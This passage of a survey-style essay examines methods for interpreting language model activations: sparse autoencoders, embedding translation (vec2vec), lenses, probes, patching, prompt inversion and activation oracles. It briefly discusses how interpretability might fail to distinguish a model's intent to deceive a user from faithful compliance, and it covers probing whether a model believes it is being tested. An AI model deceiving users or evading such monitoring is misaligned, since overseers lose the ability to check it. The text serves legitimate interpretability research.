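The first line turns the activation into a much longer list z, and the second turns z back into an approximation of the activation, x̂. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and together the columns form the autoencoder's dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights over millions of activations to make this quantity small:

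‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + … + zm)

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding x, and the other term, weighted by λ, penalizes using the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) and 5·(0.6, 0.8). Both descriptions rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors the one with a single entry. Many recent versions drop the penalty and instead limit how many entries may be active at once.

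The procedure uses only activations, so someone without labeled inputs and outputs could carry out every step except identifying what each entry responds to.

The dictionary is hard to check because nobody has a list of a real model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore used artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built activations from them, with about 20 directions active in each. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 dictionary entries. They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

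When some directions appeared far more often than others, as happens in real models, all four autoencoders scored about 0.71, which looks respectable. But three of them had found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best had found 43%. In an easier test, in which every direction was equally common, the best kind found 99.9% of them. One of the others scored about 0.67 and found 3 of the 3,200. A good copy is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the parts from which the original was made. (With real models, autoencoders that start from different random weights also learn partly different dictionaries, as Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026).)

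### Features of the activations and features of the model

An autoencoder that did find the sparsest possible description of a layer's activations could still mislead us, because the network might not use that description. The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. Activations inherit patterns from the inputs, including patterns that the network never uses.
2. A method that looks at one layer's activations in isolation can choose a description only by how accurately and compactly it captures those patterns.
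3. The description that later layers rely on need not be the most compact one.
4. So the method may find features of the activations that are not features of the model.

A network might receive people's heights and shoe sizes and use each separately. Tall people tend to have large feet, so the activations will vary mostly along a direction we might call "bigness". That direction exists in the activations, but it reflects how height and shoe size correlate in people rather than anything the network computes.

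The second and third premises are easiest to see with combinations of features. Suppose a language model represents whether a text is in French or English and, separately, whether it is a recipe or a contract. A dictionary with the entries "French", "English", "recipe" and "contract" needs two active entries to describe each text, but one with the entries "French recipe", "French contract", "English recipe" and "English contract" needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favors the combined entries, even though later layers use the two facts independently.

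The two kinds of feature can differ widely even in the tiny network. If its four inputs are equally common, one direction accounts for 93% of the variance in the pair (h1, h2), and an analyst who wanted a short summary would keep only that direction. But the output depends only on h1 − 2·h2, whose direction is within three degrees of perpendicular to the one the analyst kept, so the summary would lose nearly everything that matters to the output. An analyst who looked at the weights of the last step, 1 and −2, would avoid this mistake.

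One reply is that an experimenter can check whether a feature belongs to the model by changing it and watching the output. This test rules out features like bigness, at least when the network does nothing with them. It is worse at distinguishing a single "French recipe" feature from separate "French" and "recipe" features, because pushing an activation toward "French recipe" also makes it more French, and the output will change much as we expected.

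Another reply is that the difference hardly matters. If the aim is to translate the model's states into concepts that people have, then "French recipe" is a good translation, and we can work out afterwards how later layers use it. But the same argument applies to the raw activations. They contain everything the network represents, and we can also work out from later layers how to divide them up, which is the task the autoencoder was supposed to perform.

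I think this second reply holds for what information a model contains, but not for what role that information plays in the model's computation. An auditor checking whether a model has registered that a text is in French can use either dictionary, but an engineer predicting the effects of changing the model needs a dictionary of the parts the model actually uses.

The argument does not show that role cannot be learned without labels, because our reader can also use more of the network, such as its weights or the activations of several layers at once. But the reader cannot learn content from more internal numbers, just as it could not use them to tell the stairwell from the courtroom.

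### Networks that have learned nothing

A transformer with random weights provides a direct test because it has no learned features to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then described what each of a sample of dictionary entries responded to, and an automatic test scored how well each description predicted where the entry was active.

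In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained version scored better than the random ones. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a token received a new random vector every time it occurred, and its scores were close to chance.

A likely explanation is that a random network still produces similar activations each time it processes the same token. An autoencoder can therefore learn an entry for a single word, and that entry is very easy to describe. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this, reporting that autoencoders explained about the same share of variance in the smallest Pythia model before and after training, and that the activations of both versions reflected regularities in how often tokens occur.

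Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differ in how widely each entry's activity is spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random ones the entries were mostly active on one token or a few. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports another difference. An autoencoder trained on a random version of GPT-2, an older language model, can also get high description scores, but retraining it from a different random starting point does not produce the same features.

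The results also depend on where one looks for features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the raw dimensions of three language models, without any autoencoder. The scores were 0.76–0.84 for the trained models and 0.60–0.68 for random versions of them, where 0.5 is chance. Only one of 600 unsupervised attempts to discover features in the random models succeeded, and it grouped tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

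Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, using a trained language model but fixing part of the autoencoder at random values. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fit, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. When the experimenters used the dictionary entries to edit the model's knowledge, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. In one version, the dictionary directions could still move up to about 37 degrees from where they started, which is a lot of freedom in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, so calling that version "random" is slightly inaccurate.

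These experiments undermine the scores, but not the idea that training creates structure. A reader without labels could even detect that structure, since they can check whether a feature recurs, or how many different tokens activate it, without knowing what any token means.

### Translation without paired examples

The strongest evidence that labels are unnecessary comes from translation. Language software has long represented words as vectors, with words that occur in similar contexts near each other. The vector for "cat" lies near "dog" and farther from "Tuesday", and in a French model "chat" lies near "chien" and farther from "mardi". If the English and French vectors form roughly the same shape, rotating one set to fit the other should produce a dictionary. In 2017 Alexis Conneau and colleagues showed that a computer could translate words this way without being given any translated pairs.

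*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to whole passages of text. A network called an encoder turns a passage into a vector, known as an *embedding*. Different encoders give the same passage completely different vectors. Jha and colleagues imagine a thief who has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the encoder that produced the embeddings. The thief knows that the texts are in English and has another encoder, which works on any text. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate the stolen vectors into the ones the thief's own encoder would have produced.

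It trains on two collections of a million passages each. One encoder has processed one collection and the other encoder the other, and no passage appears in both. Small networks called adapters carry vectors from each space into a shared middle space and out again. Write A1 and A2 for the adapters leading in, B1 and B2 for the adapters leading out, and T for a network in the middle that both directions share. To translate a vector u from space 1 into space 2, vec2vec computes

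F1(u) = B2(T(A1(u)))

and F2, which goes the other way, has the same form with the numbers swapped. Training pushes these networks toward four goals at once:

- Translated vectors should look genuine. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real vectors of the target space, and the translator learns to fool it. A similar contest in the middle space makes vectors from the two encoders hard to tell apart.
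- A vector that goes into the middle space and straight back to its own space should come out unchanged.
- A vector that goes to the other space and back should also return to where it started, so F2(F1(u)) should be close to u.
- Two passages should be as similar after translation as they were before. Jha and colleagues measure this by the product of their vectors.

A translator could fool the discriminator by producing a cloud of points with the right shape, even if it sent football to the place for cookery. A consistent swap would also pass the round trip, because translating back would undo it. Preserving similarities helps because football must stay close to rugby and far from soup. When Jha and colleagues removed the similarity goal, the round trip or the contest in the middle space, the share of correct matches for one pair of encoders fell from 91% to zero.

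They tested each translation by checking whether it was closer to the correct vector than to any other in a large batch. The table excludes pairs of encoders with the same underlying design because their vectors are so similar that, on the Wikipedia text, they match almost perfectly without translation.

| Test | Candidates | Correct matches, worst to best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text like the training data | 8,192 | 82–100% |
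| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia text, to or from an encoder trained partly on images (CLIP) | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Without translation, embeddings from encoders of different designs matched no better than chance. A standard matching algorithm also did no better than chance, even though it received embeddings of the same passages from both encoders.

The translated vectors also preserve content. On tweets, a simple classifier picked a correct topic from them about as often as from the true vectors. Jha and colleagues then used an existing tool to turn translated vectors back into text. For the best pair of encoders, the text revealed something about the original in 80% of 50 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. An email saying that an expense report was ready for approval came back as a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement". The test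 was lenient, since another language model only had to judge whether the text leaked any information at all. Still, a reader with no labeled examples from the original encoder could learn what some of its vectors were about.

The method is fragile. With encoders of different designs, only 3 out of 15 training runs reached 80% correct matches, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts for their main results. A real attacker would have to recognize a successful run without knowing the right matches. The method worked nearly as well with 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder as with a million, but with 10,000 only about 1% of matches were correct.

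An embedding is also an easier target than an activation from the middle of a language model. Designers train encoders to place similar passages close together, and vec2vec relies on that structure. Nobody trains the residual stream to have it, so success with embeddings suggests, but doesn't show, that the same approach could work there.

### How similar the two worlds must be

Jha and colleagues attribute their success to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks grow more capable, their representations become more alike, because they all model the same world. Jha and colleagues defend a stronger version, in which the representations are similar enough to translate between networks without paired examples. They restrict it to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, such as text.

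The vec2vec experiments give only limited evidence that models converge on a single picture of the world. Apart from CLIP, all the encoders tested were text encoders built for much the same purpose. They may be alike because their designers used similar methods and similar text from the internet, and the experiments cannot separate this explanation from the Platonic one. The results with CLIP also varied widely. vec2vec matched one text encoder's vectors to CLIP's in 35% of cases, and CLIP's to that encoder's in 72%, but for two other text encoders it matched at most 1% in either direction. If every capable model were approaching the same representation, the choice of text encoder would probably matter less.

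For judging Miller's claim, though, the reader's need for the similarity matters more than its cause. Shape alone can identify a concept only if no other concept could take its place. In the tiny network, swapping yes and no leaves the shape unchanged. In a language model, "left" and "right" are almost interchangeable, but more people are right-handed, and a reader who knows that can tell which is which. The same reader could not tell apart two stairwell switches that people used equally often, however well they knew another stairwell.

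Shafi Goldwasser, David Gruber, Adam Kalai and Orr Paradise developed a mathematical version of this idea in 2023, with whale communication in mind. Their method uses no translated examples, but it starts with a good estimate of which messages are plausible. It searches a limited set of possible translation rules for one that produces plausible messages. If the unknown language is complex enough, the wrong rules produce nonsense and can be ruled out. The proofs concern simplified models of language and assume that what whales say would seem plausible to us once translated. If whales mostly discuss things we have never thought of, a correct translation might look like nonsense too.

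So Miller is wrong if "shared context" means labeled inputs and outputs, but a weaker claim still holds. To learn what a network's states represent, a reader needs something they already understand that comes from a similar world, such as the thief's own encoder. An English speaker's knowledge of English might be enough in principle to read an English language model with unlabeled tokens, because common words, grammar and facts about the world all leave traces in the numbers.

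The claim in this form still has practical consequences because similarity is a matter of degree. The same experiments that matched nearly all the Wikipedia passages matched only 1% of the medical records for some pairs of encoders. Reading a network without labels is likely to be hardest when it would be most valuable, which is when the network has learned something that no person understands yet and no other model has learned.

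## How reading methods connect activations to inputs, outputs and effects

Most people who study a language model know its input and output text, unlike the thief with the stolen embeddings. What they can learn about the activations in between depends largely on which of the two their method uses.

### Matching a machine's messages to human ones

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, trained pairs of networks to play cooperative games. In one game, two simulated cars that couldn't see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding. The networks could exchange messages, each a list of 64 numbers with no preassigned meaning. A car might send its coordinates at every step, or only signal that it was entering the intersection.

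No one speaks both English and this private code, but people can play the same game in English. One could translate a network's message as the phrase people use most often in the same situations. That might turn out to be "ok", which people say in all sorts of situations and which tells a listener almost nothing. Andreas and colleagues instead matched messages by what a listener could infer from them. If the speaker is in situation x_a, and the listener sees x_b and receives the message z, the listener's belief about the speaker's situation follows from Bayes's rule:

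β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a)·p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′)·p(x′, x_b)

The sum runs over every situation x′ the speaker might be in. An English phrase z′ is a good translation of z if it leads to nearly the same belief, so the method picks the phrase that makes this quantity smallest:

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. E is an average over the situations in which players would use the messages. Suppose a listener should think there is an 80% chance that the other car is near the intersection after the network's message, a 75% chance after the phrase "almost there", and a 10% chance after "still far away". The divergences for the two phrases are 0.007 and 1.36, so "almost there" is the translation.

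The formula compares only beliefs and leaves out what the listener does next. Andreas and colleagues explain this choice with an example of two languages, one with a word for "hexagon" and one with words only for "few" sides and "many". A listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but in their example the listener pulls the correct lever only on hearing "few". They preferred accuracy because they wanted people to understand the networks, and they proved that it also limits the listener's loss of reward. If the divergence is at most D, an ideal listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2D) in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. For "almost there", that limit is about 0.12.

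The translation method did well when the networks had to describe colors, but poorly in the driving game. For the driving game, Andreas and colleagues tested whether a listener could tell which of two situations the speaker had been in, a task where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Two networks using their own code succeeded 85% of the time. A simulated human listener succeeded 77% of the time with messages from people, but 57% of the time with translated messages from a network.

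The reader of these messages must supply a description of every situation that can arise in the game and a stock of human phrases. For the driving game, the phrases came from nearly 400 recorded games. If the network communicates something that no player ever said, the method still returns the nearest phrase.

A forum post, *Reflections on Neuralese*, raises a more serious objection. A request for secure code may lead to an internal state that means "I'll do this faithfully" or one that means "I'll deceive the user", and a method that interprets a state by the situation behind it would translate both in the same way. The objection holds if the situation includes only what the model was given, because the formula can detect only meaning that varies with x_a, and a decision the model makes for itself need not vary with x_a. Adding the model's intentions to the description of the situation would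 solve the problem, but someone would have to know those intentions already.

### The set of inputs behind an activation

In the tiny network, the activation (1, 0) shows that exactly one input is on, but not which one. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, turn this into a general definition, in which the information in an activation z is whatever its possible inputs have in common:

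B(z) = { x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

Here f(x) is the activation for input x, D is a distance measure, and ε is a tolerance, needed because two inputs to a real network rarely produce exactly the same activation.

Because nobody can try every possible input, Huang and colleagues train a second network, the decoder, to take an activation and generate inputs that could have produced it. They run each generated input through the original network and keep those whose activations are within the tolerance. This check keeps false members out of the set, though a poor decoder can still miss some true ones.

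Huang and colleagues looked for input strings that produce nearly the same activation in a small transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", the model should output 8, the number of v's before the bar. In one example, the letter to count was g, which occurred three times. Partway through the first layer, the strings that gave nearly the same activation at that letter all had g as the letter to count, but some contained three g's and others four. After the layer's MLP, only strings with three g's remained. At the colon, in the next layer, the set also included strings with three c's or three m's, which showed that the model had kept the count but largely dropped the letter. The researchers could see this from the strings without guessing beforehand what the activation contained, and they confirmed the count's path through the model by replacing activations along it.

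Huang and colleagues got a more impressive result from a model that adds three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. The sets showed which parts of the model encoded the hundreds digits and which encoded the tens digits. They also showed that nothing reliably carried a 1 from the ones column all the way to the hundreds, as is needed for sums like 362 + 439, where the ones add up to 11 and the tens to 9. According to Huang and colleagues, this missing carry explains every mistake the model made. Their account therefore goes well beyond recovering the model's inputs, because it also predicts the model's errors.

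The weak point is the tolerance, ε. If ε is very small, the set contains only the original input, and if it is very large, the set contains almost everything. Huang and colleagues chose a value that let them read coherent concepts from the results. This is sensible in practice, but it means the reader's own idea of a coherent concept helps determine what the activation "contains". The decoder must also be trained on relevant inputs, so somebody must know what sort of input to use. The approach gave useful results on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but the team did not try anything larger.

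### Recovering the exact prompt

A language model's activation almost always corresponds to a single prompt if the match must be exact (a tolerance of zero). Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for the usual kind of transformer, which processes text from left to right. A function is *injective* if different inputs always lead to different outputs. Their theorem covers the model's final state at the last token of a prompt, for all prompts up to a fixed length, and holds with probability one if the weights start at random values.

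The proof takes two different prompts and considers the distance between their states as a function of the weights. Apart from ReLU, the usual ingredients of a transformer are very smooth functions, which mathematicians call real-analytic, so the squared distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, which shows that the distance is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights will then miss the exceptional set with probability one, and a step of training cannot squeeze a region with volume onto it. (The tiny network is not a counterexample. Somebody chose its weights by hand, and ReLU has a corner at zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.)

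Researchers compared the internal states that 100,000 prompts produced, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the theorem to recover prompts. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens there until the model reproduces the recorded state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SIPIT needs a working copy of the model and the states at every position in some layer. The final state alone should be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

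They conclude that anyone who stores a model's states is in effect storing the user's text and should protect it accordingly. This follows, at least where the model is available. They also present injectivity as a sound basis for interpretability, because if a method fails to find something in the last state, the cause cannot be missing information. But the theorem also holds before training, when the weights are random and the model has learned nothing, so it can't be used to tell whether a model has understood a prompt or only scrambled it.

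SIPIT doesn't interpret the states either. It matches numbers with numbers, and the recovered words come from a token list the reader already had. If it returns "The capital of France is", we still don't know whether the state represents Paris, or whether the rest of the model will use it. The theorem also limits what some other methods can show, because if every detail of the prompt is in the state, a sufficiently powerful tool can find any property of the prompt there, whether or not the model uses it.

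### Labels supplied by the researcher

To look for a chosen property, a researcher can use a probe. The simplest kind fits one formula to labeled activations (say, 1 for sentences in the past tense and 0 for the rest):

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is an estimated probability that the label is 1. Between 2016 and 2019, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers used probes to compile a rich catalogue of what activations contain, including parts of speech, the roles of words in a sentence and the sentence's length.

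A probe is itself a small learning system, so it may work out the answer instead of finding it in the activation. Suppose we label each case by whether exactly one of the tiny network's two inputs is on. A linear probe, like the formula above, can get at most three of the four cases right from the raw inputs, because no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). From the activation (h1, h2) it can get all four right, since h1 − 2·h2 is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The layer has evidently made the answer easier to read. But a probe with its own hidden layer can get all four cases right from the raw inputs by learning the same calculation as the tiny network, so its success would show only what the probe can compute.

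In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a *control task*. They trained one probe to predict parts of speech and another of the same kind to predict labels assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might always count as category 17. A probe can score well on the control task only by memorizing the labels. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its *selectivity*. Probes with hidden layers were about as accurate as linear ones on the real task but much better at learning the random labels, so their accuracy on the real task was weaker evidence about the activations.

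The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still includes control tasks as part of the method, along with *amnesic probing*, in which researchers remove a property from the activations and check whether the model behaves differently. Researchers now tend to prefer linear probes and to test them on a different kind of text from the training text. These precautions make it less likely that a probe has learned the task itself. They can't help with a property that nobody thought to label, which is Huang and colleagues' main complaint about probes.

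A probe's failure can also mislead, because the information may be present even when the probe can't extract it. In the small project *Neural Babel*, one network described a rule such as "red and circle" to another in a message of 12 numbers. The receiving network used the messages to pick out the right objects with 99.6% accuracy, so the information was clearly in them. But a translator trained on more than a million labeled messages got the whole rule right only 38% of the time, and about two in five of its answers were not well-formed rules.

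### Reading through the output vocabulary

The last step of a language model, in which a set of weights W_U scores every token in the vocabulary, comes with labels already attached, because we know which token each score belongs to. The *logit lens* applies this step early, to the vector h at some intermediate layer:

softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The function norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens, which researchers can get without any training or labels of their own. The method works if the intermediate layers represent things in much the same way as the last layer. This is roughly true of late layers, but in earlier layers the tokens often make no sense.

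The *tuned lens* is meant to correct this by learning a separate translation for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. But a lens trained this way may show the final answer and miss an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that this happens and proposes a different correction, called the Jacobian lens.

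A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output of a calculation responds to a small change in each input. In the tiny network, raising h1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and raising h2 by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2, so the Jacobian of the last step is (1, −2). In a language model, the effect of changing an intermediate vector depends on the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts:

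J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The average covers every position t in the text and every position t′ from there on, so it includes effects on words the model might say much later. The lens then multiplies the vector at layer ℓ by J_ℓ before applying the model's last step:

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The tokens at the top of this list are the ones the vector makes the model more likely to output at some point, on average across contexts.

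In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top token across a range of layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the intermediate layers and "seven" in later ones.

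They also asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer" near the top. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to a "global workspace", an idea from neuroscience in which the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs in the background. Readers don't need this comparison to use the lens. The researchers acknowledge that some parts of the theory have no obvious counterpart in a transformer, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

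The lens is blind to a lot. It can name only concepts that are single tokens, so a phrase of several tokens needs an extension of the method. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and in the last few layers the lens just gives the next token. A further limitation is that models use some information without putting it into words. Given a passage whose continuation had to be in the past tense, Sonnet 4.5 continued it correctly, but "past" never appeared among the top tokens. It did appear when the question was about when the events took place. The model had the information in both cases, but only the direct question made its name show up in the lens. (Other methods train a second model to describe activations in full sentences, which avoids the limit of one token but introduces problems of its own.)

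### Information that is present and information that is used

Suppose we add a unit h3 = ReLU(x1) to the tiny network but don't connect its output to anything. In the stairwell example, we could use a probe on h3 to determine with perfect accuracy whether the top switch is up, yet setting h3 to a million would not affect the lamp. Only an intervention like this can show whether a network uses the information it contains.

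Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe three common ways to change an activation. A researcher can replace it with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value from a run on a different input. The term *activation patching* usually refers to the third. In the tiny network with both inputs on, h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and the output is 0. Setting h2 to zero changes the output to 2. Setting h2 to its average over the four possible inputs, 0.25, gives 1.5. Setting h2 to its value from the run on (0, 1), which is 0, gives 2 again.

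All three changes show that h2 matters. But no ordinary input makes this network output 1.5 or 2, or produces h1 = 2 together with h2 = 0. The changes put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, so its behavior there may not reflect what it normally does. In a large model, a well-chosen comparison run reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Cirillo and colleagues ran a sound-classification network on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of the first layer's MLP with the output it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching the second or third layer in the same way also changed the answer, so they conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for it. They are right, but patching so early is much like playing the network another recording. The result also doesn't show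 whether the patched activation contains a hum, a pitch or the absence of raindrops, a limitation that Huang and colleagues criticize in patching generally.

Patching every part of a large model takes one run per part. *Attribution patching* approximates the results with only two ordinary runs and one backward pass through the network. It multiplies the difference between each part's two activations by the rate at which the output responds to small changes in the activation. This approximation can be wrong when the response is far from linear.

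In *steering*, a researcher adds a chosen direction to the residual stream, as Lindsey did when he injected "thoughts" into a model. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test, adding the direction for "lightning" only while the model was reading the question. The model first mentioned lightning at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought.

They also measured how different a concept's presence and use can be. They made vectors for many concepts, much as Lindsey had, and split each vector into the best approximation they could build from 16 directions of the Jacobian lens and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

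They repeated the soccer and rugby experiment across 14 categories, using each part separately and scaling the changes to the same size. Swapping the lens parts of two concepts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. When they also held the lens directions at their original values in all the layers, to keep the concept from re-entering them, the rate for the remainders fell to zero.

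So almost all of what distinguishes one concept from another in these activations had no effect on which word the model said. Ranking the parts by size would have singled out the wrong one. But "used" here means used for naming something. Gurnee and colleagues picked the lens directions for their effect on what the model says, which gave these directions an advantage in a test of what it says. The past-tense example shows that a model can use information without its name appearing in the lens, and the 93% may contain a good deal of such information. An intervention can show that a part is used for some behavior, but not that a part is useless in general. Even when an intervention succeeds, several explanations may still fit the result.

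### What changes when a model is finetuned

*Finetuning* is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after it, which is about as close as an experiment can get to Miller's phrase about tracking changes in a network's states. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the finetuning. At each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer, they subtracted one activation from the other:

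δ = h_finetuned − h_original

Then they averaged the differences over all the samples, which left one vector for each of the five positions.

Researchers read these vectors with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt of repeated words so that the model continues by naming whatever the vector seems to represent. They also steered the finetuned model by adding a vector while it answered 20 everyday requests. One model had learned a fondness for cats from lists of numbers that another model had generated. Its top tokens in Patchscope included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about a cozy coffee for cat lovers.

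To avoid relying on their own judgment, Minder and colleagues gave the results to GPT-5 and had it work out what each of 33 models had learned in finetuning. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to play a game with a secret word, and one was the model that had learned to love cats. Another language model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant getting the broad topic or purpose right.

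| What GPT-5 received | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of the differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Readings of the differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The difference vectors also affect what the models do. Minder and colleagues reset each finetuned model's activations to the original model's values along δ alone. This made the models worse at predicting the text used for finetuning, and two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary text. The third, a small Gemma model, had changed so much that restoring almost any direction disrupted it. Minder and colleagues infer that the vectors are a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its errors a little by always favoring baking-related text, even at the start of a text about something else.

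Broad finetuning, such as the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace. Mixing in unrelated text also weakened the traces. When the training mix had as much web text as finetuning text, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2, although in one model the extra text also interfered with learning the false facts. Minder and colleagues warn that such narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones when researchers test their tools. Language models assigned the grades, though other graders gave similar results. Most successes were modest, with fewer than a third of the answers reaching a grade of 4.

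The differences were readable without some context that we might have expected to matter. GPT-5 was not given the finetuning data or any hint about its subject. The web text was unrelated to that subject, so the method did not rely on labeled inputs about cats or cakes. The original model served only as a baseline, so nobody needed to understand it either.

The readings depended instead on the output vocabulary. Patchscope and the logit lens return English words, and steering returns English sentences, because people know which token goes with each score. GPT-5 then needed world knowledge to identify what "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" have in common. Without token labels, a reader could still do the subtraction and find that finetuning had pushed the model in much the same direction on every text. By steering, they could even discover that the push made token 4,017 more common, but they would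 not know that the change was about cats.

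## Whether verbal descriptions of activations can be trusted

Lenses and steering return words, and a person or another model must then work out what the words have in common. Minder and colleagues used GPT-5 for this. A *verbalizer* combines the two steps. It is a language model trained to take an activation as input and write English sentences about it.

Sentences are easier to use than lists of tokens, but they can be false. Miller's second claim is that a reading that relies on context can be wrong. A verbalizer relies heavily on context because it learned English and facts about the world from much the same text as the model it describes. It can write a convincing paragraph even when the activation contains almost nothing the paragraph mentions. Researchers call such fluent but false claims *confabulations*. To find them, we need to check the paragraph against something other than how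 convincing it sounds.

### Answering questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer that answers questions. To train one, researchers need activations for which they already know some answers. Alexander Pan and colleagues got these by instructing a model to behave in a certain way, such as constructing a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. They then paired the model's activations with questions about how the assistant was engaging the user, which anyone who had seen the instruction could answer. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who call such verbalizers activation oracles, found that a verbalizer does better if it is first trained on a more general task, such as reproducing the text that led up to an activation.

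With an oracle, an investigator can ask directly whether a model thinks it is being tested. But oracles are trained only on questions whose answers researchers could check in another way, and investigators mostly want to ask questions whose answers they can't check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%. When asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. The question is part of the problem, because the oracle can use it to guess the answer. If we ask whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the fact that we asked makes "yes" a reasonable guess.

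Even a correct answer may be poor evidence of what the activation contains. Suppose the target model (the one whose activations we want to read) has processed a sentence about the United States, and a verbalizer correctly answers that the country's currency is the dollar. The verbalizer may have read "dollar" from the activation, or it may have read only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) calls information *privileged* if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

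Researchers tested whether earlier benchmarks required privileged information by giving a language model the input text and the question, but no activation. The questions covered six subjects, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline was right 64% of the time on average, as often as a verbalizer trained on Pan's data. Patchscope, which inserts an activation into a prompt without any training, was right 38% of the time. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, the trained verbalizer 61% and Patchscope 27%.

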